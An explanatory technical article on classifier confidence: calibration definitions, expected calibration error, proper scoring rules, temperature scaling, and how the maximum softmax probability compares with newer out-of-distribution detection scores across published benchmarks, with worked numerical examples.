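# Trust scores, out-of-distribution scores and calibrated class probabilities: what each number means and when they can be compared

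## What a classifier outputs, and what it means for a class probability to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class. A hospital might use these probabilities to decide which scans a doctor should look at again. Researchers have devised other numbers for this purpose, also computed from the network. A trust score is based on comparing a prediction with the training examples nearest to the input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is used to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not.

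Unlike a trust score or an out-of-distribution score, a class probability has a meaning in terms of frequencies. If a classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on many occasions, anyone with the true labels can count how often the answer was right. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probability and the fraction of those answers that were right.

### From pixels to probabilities

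A toy classifier sorts photographs into three classes: cat, dog and truck. Its network passes the pixels of a photograph through a series of layers. The last layer before the output produces a list of numbers called features, which are the network's internal representation of the image. A real network has hundreds of features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses ResNet-18, a small standard network, with 512 features feeding ten class outputs. The toy network has two features, and their values for one photograph of a cat are (2, 1).

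A final linear layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits. Each class has its own weights: say (1, 1) for cat, (1, −1) for dog and (−1, 2) for truck. The cat logit is then 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, the dog logit is 2 − 1 = 1 and the truck logit is −2 + 2 = 0. Logits can take any value and need not add up to anything. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

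p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, their total is 23.80, and the class probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck. The classifier predicts cat with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.844, which most people call its confidence.

Information is lost at each step from features to logits to probabilities. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a photograph with logits (13, 11, 10) gets the same output as one with (3, 1, 0). Going from 512 features to ten logits loses far more. This is why alternatives to the MSP compute their scores at different stages. The energy score uses the logits, including the overall level that softmax discards. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour scores use the features to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. The trust score is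 also based on distances to training examples.

### Shifted inputs and thresholds

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways in which inputs met in use can depart from the training distribution. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but still belong to the known classes. For example, a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks can still correctly label a cat photographed through a dirty lens. Under new-class shift, the inputs belong to none of the known classes, so if the same classifier is shown a horse, any class it predicts is wrong. The paper uses "OOD" for both kinds of shift, so it is worth checking which kind the test data contain when reading any paper on OOD detection.

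A system that acts on a score needs a threshold. It answers when the score is above the threshold and abstains or calls a person when the score is below it. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers. If it answers on 80 of 100 images and gets four of those 80 wrong, coverage is 0.8 and the error rate among the answers is 5%. The benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026) applies this test to language models that moderate content by sending the least confident items to a human reviewer and counting the errors among the rest.

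Researchers commonly set the threshold for OOD detection so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. If the threshold accepts 95 of 100 in-distribution photographs and 20 of 50 OOD photographs of horses, FPR95 is 20/50, or 0.40.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three photographs from the known classes (the positives) score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two photographs of horses (the negatives) score 0.7 and 0.3. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is about 0.83, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

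AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score orders the inputs, while expected calibration error and the Brier score depend on its actual values. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports all four for ten uncertainty methods.

### Three definitions of calibration

The definition in widest use comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It concerns only the predicted class. A classifier is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

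P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, not single ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) illustrates this with a single prediction made with confidence 0.7. The confidence is off by 0.3 if the prediction is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, so it cannot be exact either way. If seven of ten such predictions are right, the confidence matches the group's accuracy exactly.

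This top-label definition ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, imagine a car whose classifier gives 0.9 to "no creature" in the road. The remaining 0.1 might sit on "person" or on "animal". The car should perhaps behave differently in the two cases, but a check of the top label cannot distinguish them. Two stricter definitions can. Class-wise calibration makes the demand of each class separately:

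P(Y = k | p_k(X) = q) = q, for every class k and every value q

Among all images to which the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.1, one in ten must be a truck. Full calibration makes the demand of the whole vector at once:

P(Y = k | p(X) = q) = q_k, for every class k and every vector q

Among all images that receive the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% must belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a small example that satisfies the two weaker definitions and fails this one. Their classifier produces six different outputs, equally often:

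| Output of the classifier | Truly class 1 | Truly class 2 | Truly class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | never | 70% | 30% |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 70% | never | 30% |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The confidence is always 0.6. The predicted class is correct with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6, so the top label is calibrated. Class 1 gets a probability of 0.1 in the top two rows, and it occurs 20% of the time in the first and never in the second, which averages 0.1. The averages also match for every other class and value, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated too. But class 1 never occurs when the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Anyone whose decision depends on class 1 would be misled by that output, and neither a top-label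 nor a class-wise check would detect the error.

### Expected calibration error

Lane's review counts 82 measures of miscalibration. By far the most familiar is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

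ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here are ten predictions in two bins. In each bin the middle prediction is wrong and the other four are right.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.145. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, would show the lower bin above the diagonal and the upper bin below it.

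If all ten predictions go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.765, accuracy is 0.80, and the ECE drops to 0.035 because the two calibration errors partly cancel. With a separate bin for each prediction, the ECE rises to 0.341, even though the classifier is the same. Published ECEs also depend on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, so an ECE of 0.03 means something different in each paper.

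Cancellation can also happen inside a bin. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.8 and are right 90% of the time, and half have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time. Both averages are 0.85, so the gap is zero, even though every confidence is off by 0.1 and the more confident predictions are right less often. Noise has the opposite effect. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE comes out positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the observed accuracy in a bin varies around its true value and the formula counts every deviation as error. This effect can be large in small bins. If a perfectly calibrated classifier made Lane's ten predictions at 0.7, it would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and its expected gap would be 0.11.

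More careful estimators help, up to a point. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, compare each prediction with its neighbour in order of confidence instead of using bins. They also restate a result that limits all such estimators. If a two-class model's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any method of estimating its squared calibration error from data, there are distributions on which the method's average estimate is off by about 0.125 or more, however large the sample. An accurate estimate therefore always relies on some assumption, usually that the true error varies smoothly with confidence, which is a mild assumption for ordinary classifiers.

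### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 40% of the images are cats, 35% dogs and 25% trucks. A program that ignores the image and always outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) is calibrated under all three definitions. It always predicts cat with confidence 0.40, and it is right 40% of the time. But it is useless for telling images apart, because it gives every image the same output. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier is calibrated if it divides the inputs into groups, by any rule, and outputs the true class frequencies of each group. The program in this example puts every input in one group, so it outputs the base rates.

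Log loss and the Brier score reward a classifier for telling inputs apart as well as for being calibrated. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the class probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For the cat photograph with output (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), log loss is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04. If the photograph had shown a truck, they would have been 3.17 and 1.64.

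Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define these as rules on which a forecaster does best, on average, by issuing the distribution from which the outcome really comes; a strictly proper rule has no other forecast that does as well. A small calculation makes this concrete. Let the true chance of "cat" be 0.7 in a two-class problem, and score only the cat probability, which halves the Brier score and changes nothing else:

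| Stated probability of cat | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 0.999 | 2.073 | 0.299 |

Overstating or understating a probability worsens the expected score under both log loss and the Brier score. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize near-certain predictions that turn out wrong, and log loss becomes infinite if the true class ever gets a probability of zero. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score for that reason. Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can put too much weight on extreme probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

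The reason a proper score rewards more than calibration shows up when one takes it apart. For a two-class problem in which a classifier uses a limited set of values p_1, p_2 and so on, let w_k be the share of inputs that receive p_k, q_k the true frequency of the event among them, and ȳ the overall frequency. A few lines of algebra, set out in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), give

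Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The sum of (p_k − q_k)² measures miscalibration. The sum of (q_k − ȳ)² measures discrimination, which is how far the groups the classifier forms differ from the overall average. More discrimination improves the classifier's score. The last term depends only on the data.

Suppose half of all images are cats. A constant output of 0.5 has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.25. A second classifier outputs 0.9 for half the images, of which 80% are cats, and 0.1 for the other half, of which 20% are cats. Its miscalibration is 0.01, its discrimination is 0.09, and its Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. The constant has the better ECE, 0 against 0.1, but the second classifier has the better Brier score and is clearly more useful, because its outputs help distinguish cats from other images even though they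 are overconfident.

Real methods can also reduce calibration error while making predictions worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reexamined a recalibration technique that treats each class separately, replacing each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, and does not rescale the results to add up to 1. For seven networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, average miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.009 (in hundredths of a Brier point), the lowest of any method compared. But accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%, and the Brier score more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. An earlier paper that reported only calibration error had recommended this technique.

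Berta and colleagues use the same decomposition to justify comparing corrections to a trained classifier's probabilities by the change in a proper score, which requires no bins. Such a correction cannot add discrimination, because its only input is those probabilities. If the expected Brier score falls after the correction, the improvement must have come from calibration.

### Temperature scaling

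The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into wide use for neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. For the cat photograph with logits (3, 1, 0):

| Temperature | Logits after division | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 |
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
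| 2 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 |

A temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more equal, and a temperature below 1 makes them less equal. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

Temperature scaling chooses T after training, with the network's weights fixed. The network produces logits for labelled images that were not used in training, and T is set to the value that gives the lowest average log loss on those images. The same T is then used for every new input. Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class a logit exactly 3 higher than the other class's on each of 1,000 held-out images. Softmax turns that gap into a confidence of 0.953, but the network is right on only 800 of the images. Log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, which requires a gap of ln 4 = 1.386, so T = 3 / 1.386 = 2.16.

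Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that log loss is in general a convex function of 1/T, so the search for the best T has no false minima. At the minimum, the classifier's actual log loss equals the log loss expected if its tempered probabilities were true. They also note that the method fails when the network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, because the best T is then zero, which gives every predicted class a probability of 1. If all 1,000 predictions in the example were right, a larger lead would always lower the log loss. A perfect score can happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and one remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

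For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which adjusts the outputs with a single number and so cannot correct each class differently. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network after temperature scaling. It passed a statistical test of top-label calibration but failed the class-wise version (p < 0.0001).

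Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for one input, but with three classes it can change the order of the inputs by confidence, contrary to a common assumption. With two classes it preserves that order too, and *Safety-Flag* relies on this for flag-or-pass decisions. As a three-class example, an image with probabilities (0.52, 0.47, 0.01) has higher confidence than one with (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), but at a temperature of 0.5 their confidences become 0.55 and 0.67. Temperature can therefore change the AUROC of the MSP, though usually not by much, as well as its calibration.

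### How well calibrated are current classifiers?

The standard view that neural networks are overconfident is out of date for image models. It came from Guo and colleagues' tests of the networks of their day. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the newer ones were underconfident, with accuracy above confidence. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt ended up with both higher accuracy and lower ECE. ECE before correction is therefore a poor guide to which network will have the better probabilities after it.

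*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also found that image models trained on labelled data were slightly underconfident, while CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, were overconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports two mildly underconfident classifiers of brain scans, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.066 to 0.020 for one of them. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard against temperatures below 1 would have prevented this correction. The language models in *Safety-Flag*, by contrast, were severely overconfident and needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. The direction of the error depends on the kind of model and has to be measured each time.

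Temperature scaling is no longer the strongest correction available. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For problems with more than two classes, the best was structured matrix scaling, which adjusts the logits with many parameters and constrains them with penalties suited to the task. For two classes, the best methods were close to Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling. Flexible methods without suitable penalties barely improved on temperature scaling. Methods based on bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse, as Resin had found on a much smaller scale. On image models, most methods improved on the uncorrected probabilities. On classical models for tabular data, no method consistently did so with two classes, but structured matrix scaling was clearly better than no correction with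 more than two.

### The inputs behind the number

All of these figures hold for a particular distribution of inputs, so a claim that a classifier is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies that distribution. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to a group of photographs, half of them sharp and half dim, and is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the dim ones. Overall it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Then someone moves the camera indoors, and three quarters of the photographs are dim. The classifier is now right 75% of the time, but its confidence is still 0.8. Only the mix of photographs has changed; the network is as accurate on each kind as before. A temperature fitted on the old mix may not keep the classifier calibrated on the new one, and Ovadia and colleagues found that this does happen under covariate shift.

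Inputs from new classes can also make a calibrated classifier overconfident. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes on the list, so each class probability is conditional on one of those classes being right. If a classifier labels 100 photographs of cats, dogs and trucks with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right, adding 25 horses that receive the same confidence lowers its accuracy at 0.8 to 80 out of 125, or 64%. In an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, most methods still produced confident predictions when networks trained on handwritten digits received a dataset containing no digits. Raising the temperature T does not let the classifier indicate that none of the classes fits. As T grows, the probabilities in the toy classifier approach one third each, and the largest never falls below one third, even for a horse.

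## The largest class probability as a baseline confidence score

A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and truck must give a picture of a horse one of those labels, but it may assign that label a lower probability than it assigns to "cat" for a typical cat. If it usually does, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) will catch many of the horses, even though no value of the MSP means "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this idea in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and offered the MSP, which requires almost no computation, as a baseline for later scores to beat. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between OOD detectors, describes it as the earliest such score and still the most cited.

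### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP for two tasks. For failure detection, they ran a trained network on its test set and measured how well the MSP distinguished the images it classified correctly from those it got wrong. For OOD detection, they added inputs such as images from another dataset or random noise, and measured how well the MSP distinguished these from the test images. They did not retrain the networks for either task.

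| Training data | Group to detect | Mean MSP of that group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | The network's errors | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | The network's errors | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | The network's errors | 66% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |

The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, even though every digit label for noise is wrong. Yet the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits got even higher confidence. For example, suppose four digits get confidences of 0.999, 0.998, 0.996 and 0.94, and five noise images get 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.86 and 0.80. The noise images average 0.91, but the digit has the higher confidence in 18 of the 20 digit-noise pairs,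 which is an AUROC of 0.90.

Someone who read these confidences as probabilities might accept every prediction above 0.9, including those for three of the five noise images. A threshold of 0.995 would reject all five, but also one real digit. That threshold comes from looking at the scores of real digits, and 0.995 has no special meaning otherwise. In this example, the MSP is useful for ranking the inputs even though it is misleading as a probability.

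Hendrycks and Gimpel draw the same conclusion from the CIFAR-10 errors, which had a mean confidence of 80%. That figure is weaker evidence than the noise result, because an average taken only over errors can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. Suppose a classifier gives 80% of its inputs a confidence of 0.99 and the other 20% a confidence of 0.79, and is right on 99% of the first group and 79% of the second. It is wrong on 5% of all inputs, about the same as the CIFAR-10 network, and the mean confidence of its errors is 0.82.

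When errors are rare, a score can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that get flagged. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a random score's AUPR equals the error rate, which was 5% for the CIFAR-10 network. The MSP's AUPR was 43%, a large improvement, but a reviewer who wanted to catch most of the errors would still have to look at many correct predictions.

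The ordering was less reliable in some of their language tasks. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested on five others had an AUROC of 75%. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, had a mean confidence of 93% on weblogs and an AUROC of only 61%. But weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers, so this is covariate shift, and high confidence may well be justified for most of the words.

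### Why confidence can be high far from the data

Softmax compares the known classes only with each other. Suppose the toy classifier gives a photograph of a horse the logits (−2, −5, −6) for cat, dog and truck. All three are low, but the cat logit is 3 above the next one, so softmax gives cat a probability of 0.936. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, includes a version that replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid output, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), for each class. The same logits would then give 0.119, 0.007 and 0.002. These outputs don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. This works only if the network is trained with sigmoid outputs, because the overall level of the logits has no fixed meaning after softmax training.

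Softmax also turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 6 gives a confidence of 0.998 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks the lead grows without limit as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), between layers that are otherwise linear. The proof goes as follows:

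1. A ReLU unit either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches from one to the other, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit of class k is v_k·x + a_k.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
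3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. Unless two classes tie for the largest value of v_k·x, one logit grows faster than all the others, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to α.
4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

The last layer of the toy classifier behaves the same way. The cat photograph has features (2, 1) and a confidence of 0.844. If the features grow to (4, 2), (6, 3) and (10, 5), the confidence rises to 0.980, 0.997 and 0.99995. Temperature scaling only slows this rise. At a temperature of 2, the features must reach (20, 10) to give the same confidence as (10, 5) did before.

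The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which allows convolutions, skip connections and max pooling but excludes smooth activation functions such as GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier used GELU, so the theorem does not strictly explain their noise result. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical v_k in the same region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. "Almost any direction" excludes the directions in which two classes tie. Most importantly, the inputs must be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

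Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers brought these values back into range, every network still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

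The ranking of inputs by confidence can fail too, not just the confidence values. Hein and colleagues also altered noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence. Its mean confidence on the altered noise was 1.000, and the AUROC fell to 3.5%, below the 50% expected by chance, because nearly all of the noise scored higher than the real photographs. The theorem predicts the same high confidence for any input far enough from the training data. The ranking that Hendrycks and Gimpel found therefore held for the inputs they tried but isn't guaranteed for others.

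Changes to training can help with some of these inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence as much as possible. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the mean confidence on plain noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images much more, mean confidence stayed at 0.76. The theorem still applied to the retrained networks, although most needed larger factors to reach 99.9% confidence.

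Removing the problem altogether requires a different kind of network. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, and Hein and colleagues prove that far from the data every class probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead proposes adding an extra class whose probability provably overtakes those of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

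### Confidences that round to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a confidence close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the lead in logits exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual setting, or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic. Images with leads of 20 and 30 then have the same MSP, and any information in that difference is lost.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed this when they tried to save disk space by storing logits in 16 bits. They found that the usual 32 bits were not always enough either. For a vision transformer classifying CIFAR-10 images, which was right 98.76% of the time, they measured:

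| Precision | Share of confidences affected by rounding | AUROC for failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.16% | 69.30% |
| 32-bit | 81.79% | 85.85% |
| 64-bit | 1.88% | 94.90% |

For an older convolutional network on the same images, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic affected only 1.5% of confidences, and AUROC was 93.73% in both 32 and 64 bits. The vision transformer was more accurate and more confident, so more of its confidences were rounded to 1. It looks worse at failure detection than the older network in 32-bit arithmetic but better in 64-bit.

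A calibration check would be unlikely to reveal this, because rounding in 32 bits changes each confidence by less than one part in ten million, which makes no visible difference to the expected calibration error. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax or dividing them by a temperature first. When a newer score beats the MSP of a very confident network, the paper should state which precision was used, since part of the gain may come from rounding error in the baseline.

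### How the MSP compares with newer scores

Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives. Some, such as the energy score and ODIN, change what is computed from the logits, and many others use features. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules. It divided the OOD datasets into a near group, which is hard to tell from the training data, and an easier far group. The table gives AUROCs for the MSP and two newer scores, KNN and ASH. KNN is a nearest-neighbour score computed from the features, and ASH removes and rescales some of the features before computing a score from the logits.

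| Training data | MSP, near / far | KNN, near / far | ASH, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 90.6% / 93.0% | 75.3% / 78.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 82.4% / 93.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

No method was best everywhere. ASH beat the MSP by more than ten points on far inputs for ImageNet-1K but trailed it by more than twelve on CIFAR-10. On near inputs for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, only the temperature-scaled MSP beat the plain MSP for an ordinarily trained network, at 83.7%.

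The MSP does even better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method they tested beat softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The MSP's disadvantage on OOD inputs may also be small when there is little training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that logit-based scores tended to do better than softmax scores on CIFAR-10, but not by much.

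On this evidence the MSP is still hard to beat, but how far it trails newer scores, and sometimes whether it trails them at all, depends on how researchers build the test. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) showed this in *ImageNet-OOD* with a set of 31,807 images of new classes, which they took from the same source as ImageNet's photographs and cleared of ambiguous cases by hand. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, the MSP had an AUROC of 79.8% on these images, and the best of eight newer scores had 80.7%. On OpenImage-O, a popular test set from a different source, the MSP had 84.6% and the best newer score 90.1%.

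Yang and colleagues attribute much of the larger gap to covariate shift. Photographs from another source differ in style as well as in subject, and a score can respond to the style. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognized it with 98% confidence, and its MSP was still higher than those of 95.3% of the new-class images. On ViM, a newer score that combines features and logits, the photograph ranked above 99% of the new-class images before the zoom but only 61.6% after it. They also tried several scores on networks with random weights, for which no input is more familiar than any other, and the scores still separated blurred images from ordinary ones.

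In a standard OOD test, a score should accept every image from a known class, including those the network misclassifies. The MSP tends to be low for misclassified images, which helps in failure detection but hurts in OOD tests. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect in *One Model, Many Behaviors* on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. GRAM, the third score in the table, uses statistics of the network's internal layers.

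| Comparison (mean AUROC) | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against misclassified | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |
| Correct against OOD | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| Misclassified against OOD | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |

For any one network, the AUROC of the standard test is an average of the last two rows, the first weighted by the network's accuracy and the second by its error rate. At an accuracy of 76%, typical for a ResNet-50, the MSP would score 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2% and KNN 87.9%. If the test left out the misclassified images, the MSP would score higher than KNN, at 90.7% against 89.1%. GRAM would have the highest AUROC in the standard test, even though it is no better than chance at finding errors.

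Yang and colleagues found the same effect in Max-Logit, a score equal to the largest logit. In their test, it was 0.7 points better than the MSP at finding new classes and 2.8 points worse at finding failures. It ranked the new-class images almost exactly as the MSP did, and its advantage in finding them came from ranking the network's misclassified ImageNet images higher. Ray and Srivastava also note, in their review of earlier work, that many methods that improve on the MSP for OOD inputs are worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

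Still, the MSP ranked low in the standard test on Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks. Even the best method, SCALE, had an average rank of 5.15 out of 21, and like those of several other high-ranking methods, its results varied a lot with how the network was trained. A score that does well on the usual ResNet-50 may do worse on one trained with a modern recipe.

Mistakes in the test sets distort comparisons too. Some supposed OOD datasets contain images of known classes, and correctly accepting these images counts as an error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) took the best of 21 scores for one strong network on each of 11 popular datasets. Their average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full datasets and 12.2% on samples cleaned by hand. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes another fault, in which some tests count a class as OOD even though the detector was fitted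 on examples of it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a test that avoids both the contamination and the difference in source. They looked for images in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, that had the label "electric ray". Annotators agreed on 655. One of the 21 scores, relative Mahalanobis++, measures distances between normalized features, and it had a higher AUROC than the MSP on seven of the eight networks in the study. Four of the eight are shown here:

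| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.8% | 74.2% | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 75.7% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 73.5% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 74.4% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% |

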